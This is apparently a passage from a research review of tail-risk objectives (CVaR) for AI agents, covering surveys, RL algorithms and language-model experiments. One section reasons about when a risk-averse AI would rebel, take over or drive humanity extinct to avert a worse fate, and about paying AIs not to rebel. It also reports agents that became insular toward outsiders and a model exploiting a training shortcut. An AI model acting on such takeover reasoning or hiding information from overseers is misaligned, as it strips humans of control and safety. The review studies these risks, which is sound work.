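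Keller and Sarin asked people how to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable, but they raise the standard deviation only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00. The respondents also gave almost the same answers when asked which option was fairer, so their choice is much better evidence of concern for fairness than of any attitude to large accidents.

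Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people to compare 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident with the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

The type of hazard also matters. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear power, whereas Rheinberger found the opposite in choices about road accidents. Rheinberger's estimates imply that an accident killing 100 people is only about 48 times as bad as one killing one person. Professional responsibility may matter too. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French officials, though Rheinberger and Treich warn that these officials, who were responsible for local safety, may have had other constraints in mind.

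### Whether designers should follow these preferences

The surveys are weak grounds for making an agent indifferent to large disasters. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Respondents usually considered only deaths, not wider social harms. In the disease problem, a change of wording reversed the majority's answer, so a designer who wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide which wording reveals it.

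The motives behind the answers deserve different treatment. Wanting everyone to have the same chance of survival is a moral reason, and a designer can respect it directly by limiting how unequal the risks become. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss psychophysical numbing, in which people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows. This numbing is a limit on people's ability to imagine large losses, and designers have little reason to reproduce it in a machine.

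Standard theories of social welfare do not settle which shared losses are worst. Rheinberger and Treich show that utilitarianism is neutral about catastrophes, as are two common forms of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Some other welfare functions are sensitive to catastrophes, but under them the best policy can depend on the well-being of people it does not affect.

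Two examples in the review suggest a more practical approach. The US president and vice president travel separately so that one accident cannot kill them both. Schelling argued that a family of four should fly together, because splitting up makes it more likely that some of them will be left to grieve. In both cases, simultaneous deaths are better or worse because of what happens to the survivors. A designer who includes these consequences among the losses has less need to give the agent a general preference for or against simultaneous deaths.

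### Outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction is the largest possible loss if losses are measured in deaths, but it may not be if they are measured as reductions in total welfare, because there could be a future so full of suffering that the total is negative.

Pettigrew (2022) uses this possibility to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure and improve humanity's long future, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* In Pettigrew's model, a donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund reduces the risk of extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works toward a painless end to humanity. The model has four possible futures, and one unit of welfare is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness.

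| Future | Total welfare | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Each charity changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. A gift to the Happy Future Fund then raises expected welfare by about a billion units, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about the same amount.

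However, preventing extinction also makes the long, miserable future slightly more likely. Pettigrew argues that a decision theory that gives enough extra weight to bad outcomes will therefore favour the Quiet End Foundation. With the figures above, an agent that minimised the CVaR of lost welfare would also fund the Quiet End Foundation at every tail level from 1 in 10 million up to 99.999%. Only a wider tail includes any of the long, happy futures.

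Pettigrew suggests two reasons why moral choices might have to be risk-averse. They might follow the same attitude to risk as people's private choices, or they might reflect the attitudes of everyone they affect, perhaps with extra weight for the most cautious. Pettigrew does not insist on the conclusion and expects many readers to reject longtermists' measure of welfare or their consequentialism instead.

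Both reasons are open to doubt. Someone can be cautious with her own money and still think she should maximise expected welfare when she acts for others. The attitudes of the people affected may not support the conclusion either. Most cautious people accept a small risk of terrible suffering in order to go on living, and would hardly want an agent to treat their dislike of risk as a reason to end their lives.

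Another reply is that a donor could reduce the risk of misery directly. If the Happy Future Fund also cut the probability of the miserable future by 3 parts in 100,000, the CVaR agent would prefer it to both alternatives. This reply works only when such an option exists, and the agent would still rank the Quiet End Foundation above doing nothing.

A designer could instead assign extinction the largest loss the measure allows. The agent would then have no reason to cause extinction, but it would not distinguish extinction from something worse, just as VaR does not reflect the size of losses beyond its threshold.

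### AI systems that are risk-averse about the world

Forethought considers a similar danger in its proposal to deter AI systems from rebellion with modest pay. The proposal makes an AI risk-averse about its own resources, but the AI may want those resources only as a means to something else. If it values human welfare, and each dollar buys the same amount of welfare, it will be risk-averse about human welfare too. Such an AI might disobey risky instructions, or even try to drive humanity to extinction to rule out a worse fate.

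At α = 0.01, this aversion is strong enough that the AI would give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units of whatever it values.

**Takeover to prevent a catastrophe.** In the earlier example of a 20% risk of catastrophe, the AI narrowly preferred to cooperate because it could use its pay to soften the loss. The same holds for much larger losses, because under CARA a fixed benefit makes any loss less bad by the same factor. For a large catastrophe, the required payment is roughly

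x > (1/α) × ln( m / (c_R − c_C) ),

where m is the probability of a softened catastrophe if the AI cooperates, and c_R and c_C are the probabilities of an unsoftened one if it rebels or cooperates. With the earlier probabilities of 10.2%, 10% and 9.8%, the payment is again about $393.

An agent that minimised CVaR would give much less weight to partly reducing a loss. It would count a reduction from 2,000 to 1,606 as an improvement of only about a fifth. At a tail level of 20%, its CVaR is about 1,800 if it cooperates and 1,000 if it rebels, so it rebels. Forethought's reassurance therefore does not apply to AI systems with a CVaR objective over the state of the world.

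The prospect of pay can also persuade the AI to follow instructions that raise the risk of catastrophe. If it has a probability q of receiving and spending its pay even when a catastrophe happens, it will accept instructions that multiply the risk by up to about 1/(1 − q). That is 2 if q is 50%, 10 if q is 90% and 1,000 if q is 99.9%. Forethought acknowledges that pay may not be enough to secure obedience when the original risk is very low. For example, an instruction that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand would multiply it by 10,000, which is more than the AI would accept even if q were 99.9%.

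Even small purchases create long-run uncertainty, because they can change who meets whom and which people are born, with unpredictable effects on whatever the AI values. Control of the world would remove this uncertainty, but a failed rebellion would not. The uncertainty therefore added very little to the required payment in the earlier example, where the AI was slightly more likely to fail in a rebellion than to go unpaid for its work.

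Forethought concludes that companies should not combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints. It prefers AI systems that mainly follow instructions and respect rules. For such a system, a serious act of disobedience would count as a catastrophe, so the cautious choice would usually be to obey. Narrower goals may not avoid the problem, since an AI that valued only producing safety research might refuse any task that slightly increased the chance of all such research being destroyed.

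### Alternatives in the shield case

To avoid these problems, a designer could limit the agent's risk aversion to its own resources, forbid it to impose risk on others, or measure harm against a baseline. The table compares these options with a joint-tail objective in the shield-or-abate example. The last column assumes that A already has the shield and that all costs are unchanged.

| A's objective | A's choice without an existing shield | A's choice with an existing shield |
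|---|---|---|
| Joint tail of everyone's losses | Abate | Abate |
| Tail of A's own losses | Shield | Shield |
| A's own tail, without imposing risk on others | Abate | Abate, if keeping the shield counts as imposing risk |
| A's own tail, without harming others relative to the status quo | Abate | Shield |

An agent whose objective covers only its own resources gives no weight to the suffering of others. It therefore has no reason to end the world to prevent suffering, and for the same reason it uses the shield.

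Under a constraint on imposing risk, A may not add to anyone else's risk, so it cannot use the shield and abates to protect itself. The constraint also protects C in cases where a joint-tail objective does not. Suppose A could buy a smaller shield for 12 that diverted a loss of only 19, all of it onto C. The joint CVaR would be 31, compared with 32 for abatement, so a joint-tail agent would impose the loss on C, which the constraint forbids.

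A literal ban on imposing risk would forbid almost everything, since even a careful driver slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. The designer therefore has to allow some risk, but small risks add up. If 1,000 agents each add an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of killing the same person, that person's risk is about 9.5%. Some regulators instead limit the total risk that any individual faces, as Rheinberger and Treich describe, but someone must then divide the permitted risk among the agents.

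The constraint also gives A no reason to help. If the hazard threatened only B and C, with a total loss of 150, and A could prevent it by accepting a loss of 12, a joint-tail agent would do so, but an agent that obeyed the constraint and cared only about its own tail risk would not.

The designer can measure harm relative to a baseline, counting for each person and scenario only the amount by which A's action leaves that person worse off than the baseline would. A must then keep the CVaR of total harm to others at zero. If the baseline is doing nothing, this is the same as the earlier limit of zero on B's and C's combined CVaR, so A abates.

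The total has to leave out A's own losses. A loses 12 if it abates and the hazard does not come, so if A counted as one of the people harmed, abatement would score 12 and doing nothing would score zero. An agent that minimised this score would do nothing and risk losing 100.

The choice of baseline matters even more. If A already has the shield and the baseline is the status quo, keeping the shield harms nobody by this measure, because B and C are no worse off than before, so A keeps it. The designer could instead use a world without the shield as the baseline, but that requires judging that A was never entitled to divert the hazard.

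In Pettigrew's example, an agent that takes doing nothing as its baseline would not fund the Quiet End Foundation, because an early death makes people worse off. It might not fund the Happy Future Fund either, because preventing extinction slightly raises the chance that people will live in misery. If their suffering counts as harm, the agent has to do nothing.

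## Simulations: learning agents with individual and team risk measures

The theory so far assumes that an agent can work out which action is best under its objective. A learning agent has to find this out by trial and error, and the worst outcomes are by definition rare in the episodes it learns from.

In a common approach, a neural network estimates the distribution of future losses for each action as a list of equally likely values, and the agent takes the action with the lowest CVaR. Designers differ in whose losses they use to calculate CVaR. Some use the whole team's reward, some use each agent's own return, and others limit a safety violation that all the agents share.

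### Teams with one reward

In many cooperative tasks, the team receives a single reward, but each agent sees only part of the environment and has to act alone. Designers usually train the agents together and split the team's value into one part for each agent, so that when each agent later does what is best for its own part, their combined actions are also best for the team.

*RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CVaR into such methods. Each agent learns a distribution for its part and calculates its CVaR. Another network combines the CVaRs into a team score, which never falls when one agent's CVaR improves. No agent receives its own reward, so RMIX uses the CVaR values in place of individual rewards. It also chooses a new tail level for each agent at every step. RMIX beat earlier methods on many tasks in the battle game StarCraft II. However, Qiu and colleagues point out that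 the team score is not the CVaR of the team's return.

Agents that each minimize their own CVaR can leave the team with a higher CVaR than necessary. Suppose two agents can each either accept a certain loss of 60 or take a gamble with an 8% chance of losing 100, and the team bears the total. A single gamble has a CVaR of 80 at the 10% level, so each agent takes the certain loss, and the team loses 120. If the gambles are independent, both lose only 0.64% of the time, and the team's CVaR when both agents gamble is 106.4, so the team would do better if they gambled. If the gambles always lost together, the team's CVaR would be 160, and the agents would be right to take the certain loss. Each agent's own losses have the same distribution in both cases, so neither agent can tell from them which case it is in.

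With VaR at the same level, the agents can instead take too much risk. Each ignores its own 8% chance of an accident, but the accidents are independent, so the team has a 15.4% chance of at least one.

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, state the condition that would prevent such conflicts. For a risk measure ψ, and written in terms of losses, it is

argmin ψ( L_team(a₁, …, aₙ) ) = ( argmin ψ(L₁(a₁)), …, argmin ψ(Lₙ(aₙ)) ).

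The left side is the joint action with the lowest risk for the team. The right side lists the actions the agents choose when each minimises the risk of its own part. Shen and colleagues prove that a method can satisfy the corresponding condition for averages and still fail this one. According to their analysis, RMIX satisfies the risk condition only when the tail includes all outcomes, which makes CVaR the same as the mean.

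RiskQ satisfies the condition by modelling each quantile of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles:

q_team(ω) = k₁q₁(ω) + … + kₙqₙ(ω), with every kᵢ ≥ 0.

The team's CVaR is then the same weighted sum of the agents' CVaRs, so an agent that lowers its own CVaR never raises the team's. This also holds for VaR and for many measures that reweight probabilities.

This rule restricts how the model can combine losses. In the example, if the model correctly describes every case in which at most one agent gambles, it must predict that two gambling agents lose 200 in the worst 8% of episodes, as if their accidents always coincided. The agents' choices would be consistent with the model's estimate of the team's returns, but that estimate would be too pessimistic. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot represent every team return. They tried more flexible versions,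 which did worse in two StarCraft scenarios, so the restriction may do little harm in that game.

In a grid world with a cliff, a pair of agents lost 1 at each step and 100 if either fell. RiskQ achieved the best return on both maps. In a car-following game, it learned to avoid all crashes sooner than the other methods. Shen and colleagues also gave about half of the agents a different risk measure from their teammates. The teams did badly whether that half was risk-seeking, risk-neutral or minimising CVaR at 20%, so adding a few especially cautious members to a team does not necessarily make it safer. Apart from the crash counts, the results are mostly average returns and win rates, which are poor measures of a team's worst episodes.

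Later work has extended these team methods. Eldeeb and colleagues train drones using the CVaR of the team's return, learning only from recorded data. In *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games*, Hu and Xia (2025) use variance instead of a tail measure, so their teams maximise the long-run average reward minus a multiple of its variance. They criticise RMIX and RiskQ for relying on specially designed neural networks without convergence guarantees. They prove that if the agents update their policies one at a time, the process converges to a point where no small change gives a first-order improvement, though this need not be the best policy overall. They test the method on a group of small power grids that exchange electricity with a main grid.

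Variance is a poor substitute for a tail measure if the concern is catastrophe. A 1% chance of gaining 100 has the same variance as a 1% chance of losing 100. Hu and Xia's version of variance also measures fluctuation from step to step, so a hundred bad steps in a row count the same as a hundred spread over a year.

### Why CVaR is hard to optimise step by step

The expected loss of an episode is the expected loss at the next step plus the expected loss of the rest, so an algorithm can compute it by working backwards from the end. This does not work for CVaR at a fixed tail level, because whether a loss belongs to the worst 10% depends on what else happens in the episode.

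If the agent's plan is fixed, there is a rule that lets the tail level change along the way. Leaving out the loss at the current step, it is

CVaR_β(loss from s) = max over w of Σ P(s′) w(s′) CVaR_{βw(s′)}(loss from s′).

P(s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The weights w divide the tail among the possible next states. Their average is 1, and none can exceed 1/β. For example, if β is 10% and a state has a weight of 2, the worst 20% of outcomes after that state count toward the tail.

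In 2015, Chow and co-authors proposed an algorithm in which the agent tracks its current tail level and chooses actions accordingly. Many later methods built on this algorithm, until Hau and co-authors published cases in 2023 where it returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand explain why it fails in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025).

Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to room X or room Y. In Y, it loses 20. In X, it can accept a sure loss of 40 or gamble, with a 20% chance of losing 100 and an 80% chance of losing nothing. The designer wants to minimize CVaR over the worst half of outcomes.

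If the robot takes the certain loss, its CVaR is 40, because all of the worst half comes from X. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the accident (10% of all episodes) and episodes in Y (another 40%), which gives a CVaR of 36, so the gamble is better.

The step-by-step algorithm instead chooses the best action in X for the tail level the robot has when it arrives. The robot gambles if that level is above 50% and takes the certain loss if it is below. If the whole tail falls in X, the level there is 100%, so the robot gambles and loses 20 on average. If the tail is split evenly, the level is 50% in each room, and the average of 40 and 20 is 30. No other split gives a higher figure, so the algorithm computes a CVaR of 30.

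No policy can achieve that. The robot's real options are 40 and 36, and because they look equally good at a level of 50%, the algorithm may return the worse one. The error arises because the robot's planned action changes as the calculation changes which outcomes count as the tail. In reality, the robot follows one policy, and that policy determines which outcomes make up the worst half.

Godbout and Durand prove that this error can only make a policy look better than it is, which is dangerous in a safety measure. The error disappears if the policy's actions do not depend on the tail level. They also prove that in some problems no single rule based on the state and the current tail level is optimal for every starting level. In their example, the best policies for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a current level of 50%, but each requires a different action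 there. They recommend training a separate policy for each tail level of interest.

An older approach uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula from the beginning of this report. For a fixed threshold z, the agent minimises the expected loss above z, which it can do step by step if it keeps track of its total loss so far. The designer then searches for the best z. But tracking the total makes the learning problem much larger, because the total can take any value. In a team, an agent with a limited view also may not know how much its teammates have already lost.

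At each step, RiskQ's agents apply their risk measure to the remaining return. Even if their choices agree at every step, they may not minimise the CVaR of the whole episode.

### Splitting a safety limit among agents

A designer can also let a team pursue its task freely as long as some measure of danger stays within a budget. When the team exceeds the budget, it is hard to decide which agent should change its behaviour. Suppose three robots are pushing a load and it hits an obstacle. Perhaps one should have pushed sideways while the others kept going, but penalising all three equally can leave them deadlocked.

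Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, divide the penalty among agents according to their influence on safety. The method measures the violation at each step, such as how far the load intrudes into the required clearance around an obstacle. The cost of an episode is its largest violation, so whenever the violation reaches a new high, SafeDiSTL divides the increase among the agents in proportion to how strongly each agent's current action affects the safety of the whole episode. It calculates this influence by differentiating through a simulator.

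Suppose the load intrudes by 2 cm, moves away and later intrudes by 5 cm. The two increases are 2 and 3, which add up to the peak of 5. If the robots' influences at the second increase are in the ratio 6:3:1, their penalties for it are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average 3. During training, the weight on these penalties rises when the average peak is above the budget and falls when it is below.

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with a standard unconstrained algorithm and two earlier constrained ones. They also tested versions that split the penalty equally.

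| Task and measure | SafeDiSTL | Best equal split | Best earlier constrained method | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a load past one obstacle: safe success | 35.6% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Two obstacles: safe success | 16.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Three obstacles: safe success | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Navigating without losing contact: safe success | 43.9% | 12.0% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
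| Traffic control: trips completed, relative to no constraint | 71% | 79% | 48% | 100% |

"Safe success" means that the team reached its goal without any violation. Splitting the penalty among the agents according to their influence made a large difference when they had to coordinate their movements closely. With three obstacles, however, SafeDiSTL kept the load clear in only 17% of episodes. Some versions that split the penalty equally kept it clear in over 60%, but they almost never reached the goal.

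Equal splitting worked better in the traffic task, where six outer regions send vehicles through a shared core. The 79% in the table is for the best equal-split version among those that, like SafeDiSTL, kept the core within its limit nearly all the time.

This task also shows how a safety limit can shift a burden onto other people. SafeDiSTL cut the time vehicles spent in the core by 91%, but total time in the whole network rose by about 3%, and vehicles completed 29% fewer trips. The limit protected the core partly by making drivers wait outside it. The reward includes completed trips, so the agents take some account of these drivers, but the safety limit does not cover the longest waits.

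SafeDiSTL's constraint covers the whole team, but it limits the average of the episodes' peak violations, so it is not a joint-tail objective. A designer worried about rare disasters could instead limit the CVaR of those peaks.

SafeDiSTL's way of dividing the penalty would suit cases like the shield example better than the Aumann–Shapley rule does, because a party that cannot act receives no share. If the limit covered B's and C's losses and B's actions did not affect those losses, A would receive the whole penalty. But SafeDiSTL measures only the strength of an agent's influence, so a robot that pushes the load away from an obstacle can receive the same penalty as one that pushes it toward the obstacle just as hard.

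### Agents with their own returns

In the stag hunt, each player chooses between hunting a stag, which requires a partner, and catching a hare alone. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* tests agents in a version played on a 9 × 9 grid. A player who chooses the hare receives 2 whatever the other does, while a player who chooses the stag receives 4 if the other also chooses it and nothing otherwise.

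A risk-neutral player hunts stag if it thinks its partner will do so more than half the time. Under the form of strategic risk aversion that Qu and colleagues use, a player that expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p switches to hare once

τ > ½ ln( p / (1 − p) ).

If p is 90%, the switch comes at a τ of about 1.1.

In the experiment, the more risk-averse agents settled on hunting hare, with team returns near 20, while the less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and reached about 60. When one partner was made to take a fixed action some of the time, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters' return dropped sharply. These losses are relative to each pair's own earlier return, however. Stag hunters would have to lose about two thirds of their return before they did worse than undisturbed hare hunters.

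In the stag hunt experiment, agents with a τ of 0.05 or less are labelled risk-averse. This conflicts with the paper's own formal definition, in which a larger τ means more risk aversion, as it does in Qu and colleagues' paper. The agents' behaviour supports the experiment's labels. Risk-neutral agents in the same study learned to hunt stag, so agents with a τ near zero should have done the same if zero meant risk-neutral, but they hunted hare.

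Caution in this game can hurt the partner. A player that switches from stag to hare guarantees itself 2, but a partner still hunting stag drops from 4 to 0. The cautious player does this harm by withdrawing help its partner was relying on, not by causing or diverting an accident.

The same study used a cooking game based on Overcooked, with different results. Moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return when their partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. When agents trained with different algorithms were first paired, the moderately risk-averse ones earned roughly two to three times as much as their partners. That comparison does not show whether the partners were better off than they would have been with someone else.

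In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) study the same kind of risk aversion, which again increases with τ. In one of their games, an inspector decides whether to inspect, and an inspectee decides whether to obey the rules. As both become more risk-averse, the inspectee obeys more often, but the inspector inspects less often. Anyone the rules protect would gain from the greater compliance but might lose from the reduced inspection.

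In another of their games, an agent that cooperates receives a medium reward at each step. An agent that defects receives a high reward if the other cooperates and nothing if both defect. Cooperation is the safe choice here but the risky one in the stag hunt, so greater caution should have opposite effects in the two games. Zhang and Mazumdar mainly use their game to test whether training is stable. The rewards of risk-averse agents settled faster and varied less between runs than those of risk-neutral agents.

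### A learner that pollutes

The clearest simulation of harm to an outsider involves no risk aversion. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) places an agent on a line and rewards it for reaching a goal quickly. The agent can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute moderately, or take a costly detour that removes pollution. Pollution builds up over the episode and harms another party, the principal, who can act only by offering payments.

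Without payments, the agent learns to move fast nearly all the time, and pollution accumulates. When the principal offers a fixed subsidy for the detour, the agent takes it more often, especially early in an episode. Average pollution falls and the two parties' combined welfare rises. Helou's agent maximises its expected reward, so the experiment demonstrates ordinary externalisation and one remedy for it, but does not test tail-risk objectives.

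A tail-averse agent might need a different subsidy. In the shield example, abating costs A only 2 more than shielding on average, but it adds 20 to A's CVaR at the 10% level. A would therefore reject a fixed subsidy based on the average cost and demand more than 20. If B and C were risk-neutral, they would refuse to pay that much, because they lose only 15 on average from the shield. They could instead offer A slightly more than 20 only when the hazard strikes, which would be enough to make A abate and would cost them only about 2 on average.

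### An experiment that would test the main claim

None of these simulations measures the tail of bystanders' losses while the agents minimise their own, so they do not test the central prediction of the shield example in learning agents. A suitable experiment would vary the agents' aversion to their own tail risk and whether they can transfer losses to others. It would record the agents' own CVaR, the bystanders' CVaR and the joint CVaR in every condition.

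The shield example predicts the following results at the 10% level.

| Can A divert the loss? | A minimises | A's choice | A's CVaR | Bystander C's CVaR | Joint CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Expected loss | Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No | Own CVaR | Abate | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Yes | Expected loss | Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Yes | Own CVaR | Shield | 12 | 90 | 162 |

Greater caution should reduce the joint CVaR by 68 when A cannot divert the loss and raise it by 62 when A can. An experiment that tested only one of these conditions could make risk aversion look entirely helpful or entirely harmful.

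Further conditions could test the limits that theory predicts, by making agents compensate everyone they harm or making the shield sometimes fail.

The experiment would be more informative if agents had to discover for themselves how to shift losses onto others, for example by blocking a warehouse corridor or holding traffic back in another district. If they were given a built-in "shield" action that did this, the researchers could largely calculate the result in advance. The traffic task in SafeDiSTL would be a good starting point. Each region would minimise its own worst delays, and the researchers would record the longest waits of drivers elsewhere. The agents' rewards would have to exclude the harm to these drivers, since the aim is to find out what agents do when they have no incentive to avoid it.

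The researchers should train a separate policy for each tail level, using a method that handles the CVaR of whole episodes correctly. Otherwise, they could mistake a failure of the algorithm for an effect of the objective. They should also evaluate every policy at the same tail levels, whatever level it trained with. The stag hunt study used 200 test episodes for each level of disturbance, so the worst 1% would contain only two episodes. With 100,000 episodes, it would contain 1,000.

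## Experiments with language models

The agents in the simulations learned only from the rewards they received. A language model can also read the rules of a game, work out who loses what and explain its choice in words. Researchers can therefore ask it directly to choose between its own reward and another agent's safety, and can test whether a habit it learned in one kind of decision carries over to others. Several of the experiments below test one part of the argument on its own, though none offers a model anything like the shield.

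### Paying to warn another agent

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a text game in which one agent can pay for safety information that mainly benefits another. Each agent has a list of options with visible values. One option in each list is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. That agent can either answer an easy question for a reward, or give up the reward and pay a fee to learn the other agent's unsafe option. It can then post an anonymous warning before everyone makes a final choice.

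In the main test, a model played with one scripted partner. The easy question was worth 0.35. If the model paid the fee k, the team succeeded, and the two players divided a benefit of 1. If it kept its own reward, the team failed. A model that received a share α of the benefit and cared only about its own payoff should therefore pay when

α > 0.35 + k.

At a fee of 0.10, the threshold is a share of 45%. The pair as a whole gains from the warning at any fee below 0.65, so a model with a share of 30% would be helping its partner at its own expense. The share α has the same role as the returning share r in the shield example, except that the agent gets back a benefit instead of a loss.

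Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine fees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra began to pay at shares very close to those predicted, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. Sol never paid when its share was five points below the threshold and always paid when it was five points above. Nemotron was almost as exact.

Some models paid even when paying cost them more than they received. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of such cases and Opus in 46.3%. Opus paid only 14.8% of the time when it was five points short of the threshold, so it must have paid much more often when its private loss was larger. Both models always identified which option had the higher payoff for them, so these choices were not arithmetic mistakes. In their written explanations, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent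 away from the unsafe option.

This generosity depended on the setting. When Malenfant let the models play the full game with each other, Fable 5 paid in 55.6% of cases with no fee and in only 5.6% with a fee of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. Sol and Opus were more helpful in the full game than self-interest requires. With equal shares, a selfish agent stops paying at a fee of 0.15, but at any fee up to 0.30 the pair does better if both pay. At 0.30, Sol still paid 70% of the time and Opus 46%. The full game gives the team a single score, which may be why these models followed the pair's interest more closely.

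The experiment tests private incentives rather than risk aversion, because the scripted partner makes every payoff certain and a selfish agent therefore makes the same choice at every tail level. Adding some risk would make the objectives lead to different choices. Suppose the warning worked only 85% of the time, the fee was 0.10 and the model's share was 90%. A risk-neutral selfish agent would pay the fee, because its expected payoff would be 0.765 − 0.10 = 0.665, compared with 0.35 if it didn't. An agent that considered only its worst 10% of outcomes would keep the 0.35 and leave its partner unwarned, because in those outcomes the warning would fail and it would lose the fee.

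Rewarding the team for its result did not always teach models to warn each other. Malenfant applied GEPA, a method in which a model rewrites its own instructions based on past scores, to Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the model's use of paid information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training episodes, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so the model could avoid it without a warning. Removing this pattern reduced success to 12.5%, and reversing it reduced success to zero.

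A designer with a joint-tail objective should worry about such shortcuts, because one that fails only in rare episodes will look safe in most of the training data. Malenfant's remedy is to train on pairs of episodes that differ only in which option is unsafe. After this training, Muse and Opus continued to pay for the information and succeeded under all three patterns.

### A team that stops reporting to outsiders

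*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. They share files, post on a message board and can read each other's work. Training rewards all of them for the organisation's total result, without estimating what each contributed. This objective is joint but not joint-tail, because the training aims for high expected reward rather than tolerable worst cases.

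The researchers tested the organisation in three scenarios: a takeover, a cyberattack and a doctored safety report. No agent took control from humans or joined the cyberattack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign the report at every stage of training. However, the agents became less likely to tell people outside the organisation what was happening. This decline lasted in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, but in the safety report scenario the agents told outsiders less often only in the middle of training and then recovered.

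Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "organisational insularity". They suspect it arose because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

If they are right, a tail measure on the team's own results would not have helped. Suppose a report takes the team 1 unit of work and prevents a 10% chance that outsiders lose 150 units. If only the team's losses count, silence has a loss of 0 and a report has a loss of 1, both on average and at every tail level. If everyone's losses count, silence has an expected loss of 15 and a CVaR of 150 at the 10% level, so the team should report. A direct reward for reporting could also work, and Zarov and colleagues intend to try one.

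The agents refused to cause harm but did less to prevent it, as an agent would under a rule that forbade only imposing risk on others. They did not pass a loss to outsiders, whereas A and B used the shield to pass one to C.

The collective reward did not always make the model more willing to rely on a partner. In a stag hunt, the share of stag choices reportedly fell from 98% to 56% as the model reasoned more about the guaranteed payoff. If two players chose independently at those rates, the chance that both would hunt stag would fall from 96% to 31%.

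The small learning agents in the earlier stag hunt also switched to the safe option, but their designers had made them averse to uncertainty about their partners. Avalon-M1 had no such objective. A reward for the team's total should favour the stag if the players trust each other, so the model may have learned to rely less on its partner or to examine the payoffs more carefully.

### Sharing a risk with a partner

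*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired agents with different attitudes to risk. All the agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B, and a written persona made each one cautious, neutral or bold. An agent looked for food at one of nine locations. More distant locations had more food but a higher chance of capture by a predator, which carried a fixed penalty. After 120 rounds alone, each agent played 60 rounds with a partner. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices, and both received the same result.

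| | Chance of capture | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious agents alone | 14.5% | 7.7 |
| Bold agents alone | 58.1% | 14.7 |
| One cautious and one bold agent together | 41.7% | 15.9 each |

Working with a bold partner nearly tripled a cautious agent's chance of capture and doubled its average reward. A risk-neutral agent would welcome the higher reward despite the added risk, but the cautious agents had chosen much safer locations when alone.

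The language models in each pair moved toward each other's choices, as 764 people had done in the same task. The bolder partner moved further among the people, but the more cautious partner did among the language models. Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player put on the partner's outcome. The average was 0.21 for the language models and 0.34 for the people, and 42% of the language models had a weight of zero or less.

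These weights are weak evidence about concern for another agent's losses. Both partners always receive the same amount, so their joint CVaR is twice each one's own CVaR, and an own-tail agent ranks locations the same way as a joint-tail agent. The weights more plausibly reflect how far an agent adapts to its partner's taste for risk. Separating the objectives would require letting an agent choose a location that is safer for itself but more dangerous for its partner. The study also used only one model, and the assigned personas may have made the agents more rigid than people are.

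### Attitudes to risk without special training

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how cautious nine models are by default. They offered each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and varied the sure amount to find where the model had no preference. They also varied the type of prize and whether it went to a human user, another model or the model itself.

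Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral. GPT-4.1 had no preference between a sure 7.57 tokens and a gamble that paid either 20 tokens or nothing. The figure for GPT-5.6 was 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as fully risk-neutral. Many of the latest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treated the scenarios as arithmetic problems, and their choices depended little on what the prize was or whether a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose.

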